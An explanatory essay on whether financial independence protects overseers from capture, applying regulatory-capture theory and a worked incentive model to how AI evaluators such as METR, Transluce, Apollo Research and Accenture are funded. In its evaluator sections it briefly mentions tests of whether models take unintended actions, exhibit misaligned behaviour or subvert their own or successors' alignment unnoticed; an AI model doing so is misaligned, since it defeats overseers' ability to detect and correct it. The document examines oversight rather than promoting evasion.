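# Can financial independence keep AI auditors and safety bodies from being captured?

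## What is capture, and how could an overseer's own money prevent it?

Judges, bank inspectors, company auditors and drug regulators check people who often have more money than they do. Such an overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, or some other narrow group, instead of the public it answers to. One old remedy is to give the overseer money of its own. Many constitutions forbid governments to cut a sitting judge's salary. Some regulators charge fees and levies (compulsory charges on every firm in an industry), so they don't have to ask a legislature for a grant each year. Some research institutes pay for their work with the yearly return on an endowment, which is invested capital. These arrangements aim at financial independence, meaning an income that depends neither on what the overseer finds nor on the goodwill of anyone its findings affect.

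Third-party evaluators are a new kind of overseer, outside organisations that test AI companies' models or review their safety practices. Some have staff who work inside a company and can see its internal systems. Most are much smaller than the companies they examine. Whether having their own money would protect their judgement depends on what capture is and how it happens, and scholars have argued over both for more than fifty years.

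### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

Most accounts of capture begin in 1971 with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works chiefly for its benefit. Stigler listed four favours an industry may want from the state's power to compel people, which no private firm lawfully has: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers serve an industry better than cash, because cash attracts newcomers who share it. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Rules can also hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana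 let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea has become inseparable from it. Later economists also learned from Stigler to infer that a rule exists for the sake of whoever gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this inference is far too easy, because every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is bound to succeed. Their example of thin evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because the older such a commission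 grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss therefore include intent in their definition. Regulation is captured only if it turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must then provide an account of the public interest that others could disprove, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. Few accusations meet this standard, and although Carpenter and Moss think US airline regulation comes closest, they have doubts even about that case. They accept that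 such a strict standard may lead them to miss real cases, but think observers currently allege capture too often.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rules or to replace both the policy and the agency. The distinction also applies to auditors, but because people rely on audits, a false clean report may leave them worse off than no audit would.

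Two parts of this test need adjusting for auditors and evaluators. The first is the public interest, which is hard to define for a whole field of policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the statutes a legislature has passed might serve as the benchmark. An auditor has the narrower duty of reporting truthfully, which others can check by repeating the measurements, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

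The other is intent. Suppose an evaluator softens a report because it fears losing next year's contract, though the company never asked it to. This is hard to count as capture on the strict test, since the company did nothing, but the report's readers lose just as much as if it had. Intent matters a great deal when accusing somebody, but less when deciding how to fund an evaluator, which should depend on how the incentives would affect a person of ordinary honesty. Carpenter and Moss's demand for evidence of a shift is still worth keeping. Taking a company's money or agreeing with it is reason to examine an evaluator more closely, but isn't proof of capture.

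### How influence reaches an overseer

The most obvious way to capture an overseer is to pay it. The payment may be a bribe or a gift, but it may also be the ordinary audit fee, which a satisfied client will pay again next year. Much of the economic theory after Stigler modelled influence as an auction, in which officials sell favours to the interest group that bids the most.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds threats to bribery. The title, "silver or lead", is the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges. In the paper's model, granting a corrupt favour harms the official, whether through guilt or risk, and a group that can only bribe must compensate for all of that harm. A group that can also threaten pays only the difference between that harm and the harm it threatens. If bending a decision is as bad for an official as losing $200,000, and the group can credibly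 threaten harm worth $150,000, a bribe of $50,000 is enough, because the official then ends up $150,000 worse off either way. Threats therefore let groups buy favours they could not otherwise afford. They also make public office less attractive, so able people stay away from it.

The punishments Dal Bó and colleagues have in mind are violence, legal harassment and smear campaigns. A threat to an overseer's budget works the same way and is much easier to make legally. It also works on people whom no bribe would tempt. *Capture by Threat*, an earlier paper by Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), models a world in which every politician is honest and interest groups can use only threats. It advises the public to make pressure harder to exert and to give those in power "rents", the economist's word for income above what a person could earn elsewhere.

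A regulated company can also reward an official later, with a job. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice president at a regulated company. They add that such a case makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. This kind of influence doesn't require any payment while the official is in office, and the official may never consciously plan it. A junior inspector who hopes to work in the industry one day has a reason to avoid becoming known there as difficult.

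A firm can also capture its overseer by controlling information. An overseer can judge only what it sees, and the firm usually decides much of that. It can select, delay or withhold material, or send more than anyone can read. AI companies have even more control over what evaluators see than most inspected firms do, because the system being tested is on the company's own computers.

Shared outlook and social ties can lead to capture without money or secrecy. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, uses the term "cultural capture" for industry influence that works through relationships and status. According to a summary in ProMarket, Kwak argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis leaned towards the views of people they saw as part of their own group, people they regarded as higher in status, and people they knew socially. The theory is attractive but, as Kwak concedes,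 very difficult to test, because any regulatory decision has many possible causes and nobody keeps data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest which channels of influence mattered in American AI policy at the start of 2024. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems get attention, came up in 15 of 17 interviews, open advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, information management in 9, and cultural capture through status in 7. The researchers left out bribes and private threats as less relevant to the United States. Most of the experts did not think AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence companies had. These are a small sample's opinions about lawmakers and officials, and the pattern could differ for evaluators who depend on contracts. Still, much of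 the influence the experts described does not pass through an overseer's finances, so having its own money would not directly protect an overseer against it.

### Wealth, high pay and protected income

Where influence does run through money, people use "financial independence" for arrangements that work in quite different ways.

Private wealth makes a favour worth less to the person who receives it. An extra $200,000 matters far less to someone who has $50 million than to someone who has little. *An Income-Satiation Model of Efficiency Wages* (Rasmusen, 1992) calls this effect satiation and shows that a higher wage can also produce it. In its numerical example, the going wage is 1 and a worker could steal goods worth 1. Detection is too weak to stop the theft at that wage, but a wage of 1.15 stops it. The employer could instead pay 0.78 and tolerate theft, since the chance to steal would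 still attract workers, but paying the extra 0.37 avoids a loss of 1.

Satiation can help prevent capture only if the temptation is at least partly money and the punishment is at least partly something else, such as prison or disgrace. Wealth does little against flattery or friendship. If the only punishment is a fine, a rich overseer may mind the fine less as well, and the effect can vanish.

High pay works through fear of loss, because an inspector who earns far more than any other employer would offer has a reason to protect the job. Rasmusen calls this bonding, and the classic statement is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). The idea is much older. Adam Smith observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earn more than equally skilled workmen because of the precious materials entrusted to them.

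Protected income removes a funder's power to punish an overseer. Examples include a salary that no minister may cut, a levy that firms must pay whatever the regulator decides, and an endowment already in the bank. Protected income does not make a bribe less tempting or give the overseer more to lose if caught taking one.

An overseer can have one of these protections without the others. A billionaire legislator may still lose the next election for offending a party leader. The staff of an endowed institute may have a secure budget but modest salaries, and may hope for a better job in industry. Senior judges in rich countries often have both high pay and protected pay, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour which of the two protects them from capture.

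### A worked example

Becker and Stigler's idea fits in one line of algebra, which Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out for students. An official earns w in the post and could earn v elsewhere. A bribe is worth b. With probability p somebody detects the corruption, and the official then loses the bribe and falls back to v. Honesty pays if

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

The less likely detection is, the larger the premium has to be. For a bribe of $200,000, the premium has to be $200,000 if the chance of detection is 50%, and $1.8 million if it is 10%.

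A small extension adds the threat to funding. Let R be how much more the post is worth in total than the overseer's next-best job. A biased favourable finding brings the overseer a benefit b, but with probability p the bias is detected and the overseer loses both the benefit and the post. An honest adverse finding leads to a loss of funding F with probability q. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

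An overseer who reports honestly can expect R − qF. One who shades the finding can expect (1 − p)(R + b). Honesty is at least as good when

pR ≥ qF + (1 − p)b,

which is the same as p ≥ (qF + b)/(R + b). With F at zero this is Becker and Stigler's condition again.

Take b = $200,000, R = $1 million, q = 0.3 and F = $500,000. The expected cost of honesty is then $150,000 in lost funding, on top of the $200,000 forgone. Dividing $350,000 by $1.2 million gives 0.29, so the overseer stays honest only if somebody would catch at least 29% of biased findings. With the funding threat gone, the figure falls to 17%. Secure money has cut the need for detection by a little over two-fifths, and a good deal of the need remains, because the benefit for a kind report is still on offer. Other changes to the same numbers give other thresholds:

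| Change to the starting case | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| No funding threat | 17% |
| Premium doubled to $2 million, funding threat still there | 16% |
| No funding threat and premium doubled | 9% |
| Wealth halves the value of every dollar at stake | 29% |
| Same wealth, but half the loss from detection is disgrace, which wealth does not soften | 21% |

The wealth rows show why Rasmusen's conditions matter. If a rich overseer cares half as much about the benefit, the funding and the salary, their relative weight stays the same, and so does the overseer's choice. Wealth helps only to the extent that the overseer also risks losing something other than money.

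The table shows a large benefit from high pay, but only on the assumption that an honest finding can never get the overseer dismissed. Suppose that the offended party, instead of cutting a budget, has a 30% chance of getting the overseer dismissed. The detection needed then rises to 42%. Doubling the premium lowers it only to 36%, and no premium can bring it below 30%. A bigger salary gives the overseer more to lose from being caught, but it also strengthens the threat of dismissal for an honest finding. Generous pay without security of tenure could therefore easily do less to prevent capture than expected.

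The chance of being caught may also fall as corruption spreads, as in one model in Olken's lecture, because fewer honest colleagues are left to notice or report it. If the chance of detection equals the share of overseers who are honest, then in the starting case an overseer does better by staying honest until more than 71% of the others are biased. With secure funding, that threshold rises to 83%. The same pay and budget rules could therefore sustain honest auditing in one profession and fail in another, and a temporary crackdown could have lasting effects.

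The model treats an organisation as one person, although a funding cut hurts the whole body while a job offer goes to a single employee. It also leaves out conscience, which would make bias less attractive, and Kwak's cultural capture, where the overseer takes no benefit and sincerely believes the soft finding is right. Incentives have little effect on such an overseer, who does not think there is anything to hide.

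### Who else loses the power to punish

In the worked example, the funding guarantee only removes the penalty for honesty. Real guarantees also reduce accountability. The rule that stops a minister from sacking a judge over an unwelcome verdict also makes it hard to sack a lazy or biased judge, and a regulator that doesn't have to ask a legislature for money avoids having to explain itself there each year.

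The calculation so far assumes that an overseer loses its post whenever its bias is detected. Suppose instead that a guarantee removes the funding threat entirely, but the protections around the post let half of the detected offenders stay and keep what they gained. The chance that bias is both detected and punished must still reach 17%, so the chance of detection must reach 33%, which is higher than the 29% needed without a guarantee. In this example, the guarantee helps only if at least four in seven detected offenders still lose their posts.

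Becker and Stigler's proposal has a related problem. They suggested recovering the cost of a large wage premium by charging officials a fee when they take the job, so that they earn only the market rate over a career. Because audits also cost money, the state could in theory raise the premium and the fee together and let the chance of detection fall almost to zero. Olken objects that a state holding large entry fees would be tempted to misuse the power of dismissal, which keeps officials honest, by firing people without cause.

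Dal Bó and colleagues analyze this tension most precisely, in a model of legal immunity for officials. Their example is Argentina in 2002, where the International Monetary Fund wanted immunity for the central bank's directors because commercial banks found it easy to take regulators to court. The central bank's new president publicly asked for immunity and resigned when Congress refused. In the model, immunity protects honest officials from false accusations, but it also protects corrupt officials from true ones. It would always help if threats were the only danger, and always make matters worse if bribes were. When both are present, the effect depends on how well courts can tell true accusations from false ones. Immunity reduces capture where courts do this badly, because it then mostly blocks harassment, and increases capture where they do it well, because it then mostly blocks justified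 cases.

This result is theoretical and doesn't give exact predictions, but its logic also applies to budgets and contracts. The public loses almost nothing by guaranteeing an AI evaluator's income if the only party able to cut it off is the company whose model it tests, because that company was never going to punish bias in its own favour. But if a competent public authority is ready to remove the evaluator for proven bias, a guarantee that also prevents removal gives up a valuable safeguard. A narrower guarantee could forbid cuts in response to findings while still allowing removal for proven bias. Whoever rules on what counts as proof would then need protection from the same pressures.

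## Who pays for the evaluation of AI models today?

AI evaluators do not yet have such guarantees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Evaluators rely on a mix of company salaries, contracts, donations and government budgets.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model, the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. Some evaluations measure ability. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for example, studies what AI agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to doing AI research on their own. Others examine conduct, such as whether an agent might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards to find weak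 points, which is called red-teaming. AI companies do much of this work themselves. They also bring in outside researchers who, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), look for safety loopholes the companies have missed.

### Most evaluations come from the companies themselves

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. System cards are the documents in which companies describe a model and the tests they relied on. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so were external, a little over two per system card.

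Different AI companies use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators take money from companies whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that the funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders picked evaluators at random.

A young field that needs rare technical skills may have few funders for innocent reasons, so concentration alone doesn't show bias. But it does mean that an evaluator who falls out with one funder has few others to turn to, and that one funder's preferences can affect many evaluators at once. The count covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, misses any outside report that no company cites in a system card, and gives a minor test the same weight as one that delays a release.

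The risk of undetected bias also depends on what the company pays for. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that Anthropic offered to pay outside developers to build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) soon after it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Other people can run a public benchmark and notice if it is biased in the sponsor's favor. Few people can repeat a confidential investigation inside a company, so bias is much harder to detect when a company pays for that kind of work.

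Internal evaluators have no financial independence, since the company whose models they evaluate can cut their budget, withhold a promotion or dismiss them. Some companies have another body that oversees them. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outside evaluators can take disputes to the committee, and at least one of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will give it a full, unredacted report.

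The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly hold company stock. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, though its terms can be amended.

The rule on stock removes one motive for the trustees to approve a risky release, the prospect of getting richer, but it doesn't secure their power. In terms of the worked example, they gain less from a biased decision but may still fear losing their position after an honest one. How much they have to fear depends on who can amend the trust and how easily.

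### Payment by the company: Accenture

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, on September 18, 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments (checks of whether a model acts as its developers intend). The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's.

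Anthropic and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years to build capacity for evaluating frontier AI models. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026) describes each company as "committing" that sum, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. The difference matters because a company can quietly scale back an expected investment after a report it dislikes. The $1 billion is what each company expects to spend on capacity, not a fee, and Accenture is funding its own share.

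Anthropic will also fund the evaluation work directly, just as companies ordinarily pay their own auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying only because neither existed yet. Accenture also pays Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. If the two fell out over an evaluation, Accenture could lose a client and damage its relations with an important supplier.

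Accenture's size gives it some protection. It takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so losing Anthropic's fees would hurt it far less than losing a main funder would hurt a small nonprofit. But that may not protect the people doing the work. The managers at Faculty who run the Anthropic account may owe much of their standing to it, and they will decide how to word a difficult paragraph.

Accenture's own investment pays off only if there is a lasting market for evaluations, so its incentives depend on who chooses the evaluators. AI companies currently choose their own, and if that continues, Accenture has reason to be known as easy to work with. It would have good reason to protect a reputation for rigour if governments, insurers or business customers decided whose evaluations count.

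A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. One criterion was independence, which meant that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may well meet that standard, given its size, but a small firm that got most of its income from Anthropic would not, even if its staff were honest.

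### Donations and free tokens: METR

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded mostly by donations and publishes a list of its supporters. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Since then it has received money from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and from Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

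So no AI company can cut METR's cash income. It is harder to judge whether losing any single donor would do serious damage, because the donor list gives names but not amounts. METR would be much better protected with twenty donors giving 5% each than with one giving 80% and nineteen sharing the rest.

AI companies give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". Companies bill for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text, so free tokens amount to free use. METR uses them for evaluations and also for its research and engineering. Using them for evaluations seems fairly harmless, since somebody has to pay to run the model being tested, and it is reasonable for its maker to do so. Free tokens for general engineering are closer to a subsidy. If the companies stopped supplying them, METR would have to raise the money elsewhere or do less.

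A recent report offers some evidence of how METR behaves under this arrangement. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NPR reports that the findings raised concern in the field about how close the top companies are to having AI build its own successors. METR was evidently able to publish something uncomfortable about a company that supplies it with tokens, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This single report is encouraging, but outsiders can't compare it with what an evaluator who owed the companies nothing would have written.

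Donations can also be irregular, regardless of what an evaluator finds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article from 2026, gives the example of Redwood Research, an independent lab that works on AI safety methods. Redwood's revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The fall was less severe than it looks, because US charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, and the lab still spent about $2.9 million in 2024. But its assets had shrunk from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and at its 2024 rate of spending, the remaining money would last a little over two years.

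Nothing suggests that donors were punishing Redwood. According to the same article, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 eliminated roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, a loss that was also unrelated to anyone's research. But a lab that must raise its whole budget again every two or three years has to keep considering what donors like. Reserves help because an evaluator with two years' spending in the bank has time to replace a donor it has offended.

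### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are more mixed. On November 16, 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside. All four study how models behave or how to detect misbehaviour, but they aren't all funded in the same way.

Transluce has published its terms most fully. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, which starts in early December. OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Evaluators use these up in doing the job and would find it hard to turn them into personal gain. Transluce must still pay its staff from other money during the pilot, so its own funders in effect subsidise the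 assessment of one of the richest companies in the industry.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but it is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. If AI companies became important customers for it, Apollo would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them even if the assessment earned nothing.

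Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an overseer. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He infers this from the task, since the terms of payment are unclear here as well. Contract work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a client fix its problems is a different job from reporting them to the public.

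| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Money from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | No cash; AI companies supply free tokens |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment; computing, devices and workspace |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone would notice | Unclear |
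| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear; Mowshowitz suspects contract work |

Goodfire's case also suggests that a ban on fees would miss another financial tie, the prospect of being bought by an AI company. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire cares about staying separate. But a startup's owners usually hope to sell their shares one day, and OpenAI remains a possible buyer. A nonprofit such as METR or Transluce has no shares to sell, so the organisation doesn't face this temptation, though its staff may still hope for a job at an AI company.

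### Government institutes

Governments fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an AI company that dislikes their findings can't cut off their funding by letting a contract lapse. It would have to persuade ministers or legislators to act, which is slower and more visible, though large companies lobby governments all the time.

The danger for these institutes comes more from their own governments. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation". An elected government is entitled to change its priorities, and neither decision would count as capture on Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence that companies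 deliberately brought it about. But the decisions show how easily a government can restrict what an evaluator it funds may study, even without cutting its budget.

Government money also reaches private evaluators. The British institute is a donor to the nonprofit METR, and the European AI Office is one of METR's clients. Having varied sources of money helps METR because a British minister, an official in Brussels and an American foundation are unlikely to object to the same report. But a change in British policy could also affect METR's budget.

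### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator can refuse all money from AI companies and still depend on people who have invested in them. This is the main charge in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) against the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

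The clearest case is SaferAI, which scores twelve companies' safety practices against 65 criteria. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it rates companies, and Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings.

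SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, which the article cites as evidence that the ratings aren't simply friendly. This evidence is fairly weak, because an investor in Anthropic probably cares more about how the company compares with its rivals than about its absolute score. A tough rater that marked everyone down and left Anthropic on top would suit such an investor quite well. Strict standards can favour whichever firm finds them easiest to meet, much like the barriers against competitors that Stigler described. SaferAI's ranking may still be right, since Anthropic may have the best practices of the twelve companies. Comparing the ranking with those of raters who have no connection to Tallinn would test this.

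The largest donor, Good Ventures, is harder to classify. It is the philanthropic vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants. The newsletter article estimates that the two have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all the funding that could be tracked. But the same article later gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011, so at least one of the statements is wrong. Coefficient Giving doesn't dispute that the field relies heavily on it, and has published an appeal titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

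Its ties to Anthropic are personal as well as financial. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that this had influenced any grant.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles, and links to an account of a couple giving away a Facebook fortune. The reply has some force, because once a stake belongs to a charity, the donor no longer gets richer when the shares rise. But the charity has more to give away when they do, so everyone who depends on its grants gains a little from the company's success.

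Their gain is easy to overestimate. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion of one AI company's shares and gives away 5% of that ($50 million) each year, including $2 million to an evaluator. The evaluator then publishes a damaging report that lowers the share price by a tenth. If the charity cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses $200,000. If the company itself paid the $2 million, it could withdraw the full amount. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most plausible ones because the charity spreads any loss across everyone it funds.

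The bigger risk is that donors are free to choose whom they fund. A donor who disliked the report could decline to renew the full $2 million, even without owning any shares. Donors can also have influence without punishing anyone, if they mostly pick people who already share their views. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was turned down, complained of "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". As a rejected applicant, the founder is not a neutral source, but the complaint is consistent with the ICML paper's finding that funding is more concentrated than chance would produce.

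METR has tried to avoid this position. The organisation it grew out of received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but according to the newsletter article, METR has since deliberately moved away from that funder. It still has a tie to the network, because its list of supporters includes money given on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies doesn't cover investors such as Tallinn. This connection to Anthropic's share price is two or three steps removed, and METR has many other donors, so the effect on its judgement is probably small. METR also commits to disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

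Such rules will soon be harder to apply. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter article estimates could come to $37.8 billion. They have named no recipients. If evaluators received 1% of that, they would get $378 million, more than the article estimates Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety research since 2017. METR's rule bars donations made by, or at the direction of, a founder who still works at Anthropic. It is less clear whether the rule would bar a grant from a foundation that a founder had funded but no longer controlled.

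## Do rich and self-funded politicians vote more independently?

Rich candidates often tell voters that nobody can buy them. This claim conflates independence from donors with independence from one's own financial interests. Candidates who pay for their own campaigns owe nothing to the people who would otherwise have funded them. But wealth doesn't obviously free politicians from their own financial interests, because rich people usually own assets whose value depends on government decisions. Researchers can study both kinds of independence in the US Congress, whose members must disclose who gave to their campaigns and, in broad ranges, what they own.

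### Candidates who pay for their own campaigns

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court reasoned that using one's own money "reduces the candidate's dependence" on others. But most self-funders lend the money to their campaigns, as the Court noted in *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), citing the political scientist Jennifer Steen's *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006). These candidates usually hope to be repaid, and after election day the repayment has to come from donors.

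The most direct comparison of self-funders with other members goes against the rich candidates' claim. Ovtchinnikov and Valta (2022), in *Self-Funding of Political Campaigns*, found that self-funders' votes were significantly more sensitive to contributions from the interest groups affected by those votes, especially among Republicans. On its own, this is only a correlation. Interest groups may give to members who already agree with them, and self-funders tend to run in closer races, so they may worry more about the next campaign.

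A law Congress passed in 2002 provides better evidence. It barred campaigns from using more than $250,000 of post-election contributions to repay a candidate's own loans. This made it much harder for politicians with larger loans to recover their money from donors, but didn't affect those with smaller loans or none. According to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the Cruz case, a 2020 version of Ovtchinnikov and Valta's *Debt in Political Campaigns* showed that before the change, politicians with campaign debts were more likely than others to switch their votes after receiving special-interest money. After the change, those with debts above $250,000 responded less to contributions and behaved much like colleagues without debts.

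If lenders were simply the kind of people who listen to donors, the new rule should not have affected them. But the rule also changed who made large loans. The share of Senate candidates' loans that were for exactly $250,000 rose tenfold, so many candidates evidently stopped at the limit. Those who still lent more may have been rich enough not to care about repayment, which would also make them less responsive to donors.

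The Court struck the limit down in 2022. The majority gave the research little weight, partly because Ovtchinnikov and Valta couldn't distinguish votes traded for money from ordinary influence and hadn't fully established cause and effect. The first objection matters much less here than in American constitutional law, where the Court accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent an exchange of favours. A politician whose votes follow donors' money isn't independent of them, even if nobody struck a deal.

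Ovtchinnikov and Valta also found, however, that self-funders raise less money from individuals and special interests. If a self-funder took half as much as a colleague but responded one and a half times as strongly to each dollar, donors would move the self-funder's votes only three-quarters as far. The greater sensitivity to each contribution therefore shows that donors still influence politicians who pay for their own campaigns, but not that they have more influence over them overall.

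Rich candidates also have a reason to keep raising money. *Campaign spending and spurious correlations* (Brown, 2009) found that in races for state governor, a candidate's own money had a far weaker effect on the result than money raised from others.

An overseer that invests its own money and hopes to recover it from the industry, as Accenture may be doing with AI evaluation, is in much the same position as a candidate who lends money to their own campaign. A foundation that pays for the same work from its endowment and expects nothing back is closer to the self-funded candidate the Court had in mind in 1976.

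### Voting on one's own fortune

Wealth alone gives legislators a personal interest in the estate tax, which the United States charges on what people leave when they die. Griffin and Anewalt examined how members of Congress voted on estate-tax proposals in 2005 and 2006. They explained that if the 2001 tax cuts expired, the rate would return to 55% and the exempt amount would fall to $1 million. An estate of $10 million would then owe nearly $5 million.

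Richer members were more likely to support repealing the estate tax, even after Griffin and Anewalt allowed for other influences. But Nancy Pelosi opposed repeal despite her large personal fortune, and Curt Weldon, a Republican, supported it though he had nothing to gain, according to Raw Story's *Personal wealth influences legislators opposition to estate tax study finds* (2013). Griffin and Anewalt called wealth only "one factor among several".

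A study like this compares people who differ in many ways besides wealth. Someone who has built a fortune may sincerely think taxing inheritance is wrong, and might have thought so without the fortune. Researchers can statistically control for factors they have measured, such as party or district, but nobody has a good measure of sincere belief.

Kraus and Callaghan (2014), in *Noblesse Oblige*, looked at a wider range of issues. They took 13 bills from 2010 to 2012 that a left-leaning think tank had classified as increasing or reducing economic inequality, and recorded which of 430 House members had sponsored them. Members gained a point for each bill they sponsored that would increase inequality and lost a point for each that would reduce it. The study used sponsorship instead of votes because sponsorship depends less on which party controls the House.

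Democrats scored −4.6 on average and Republicans 1.3. The effect of wealth was small compared with that gap. An additional $29 million, which is one standard deviation in this very unequal group, was associated with a score roughly 0.3 points higher, or about a third of one bill. This link appeared only among Democrats, whose richer members sponsored fewer bills to reduce inequality.

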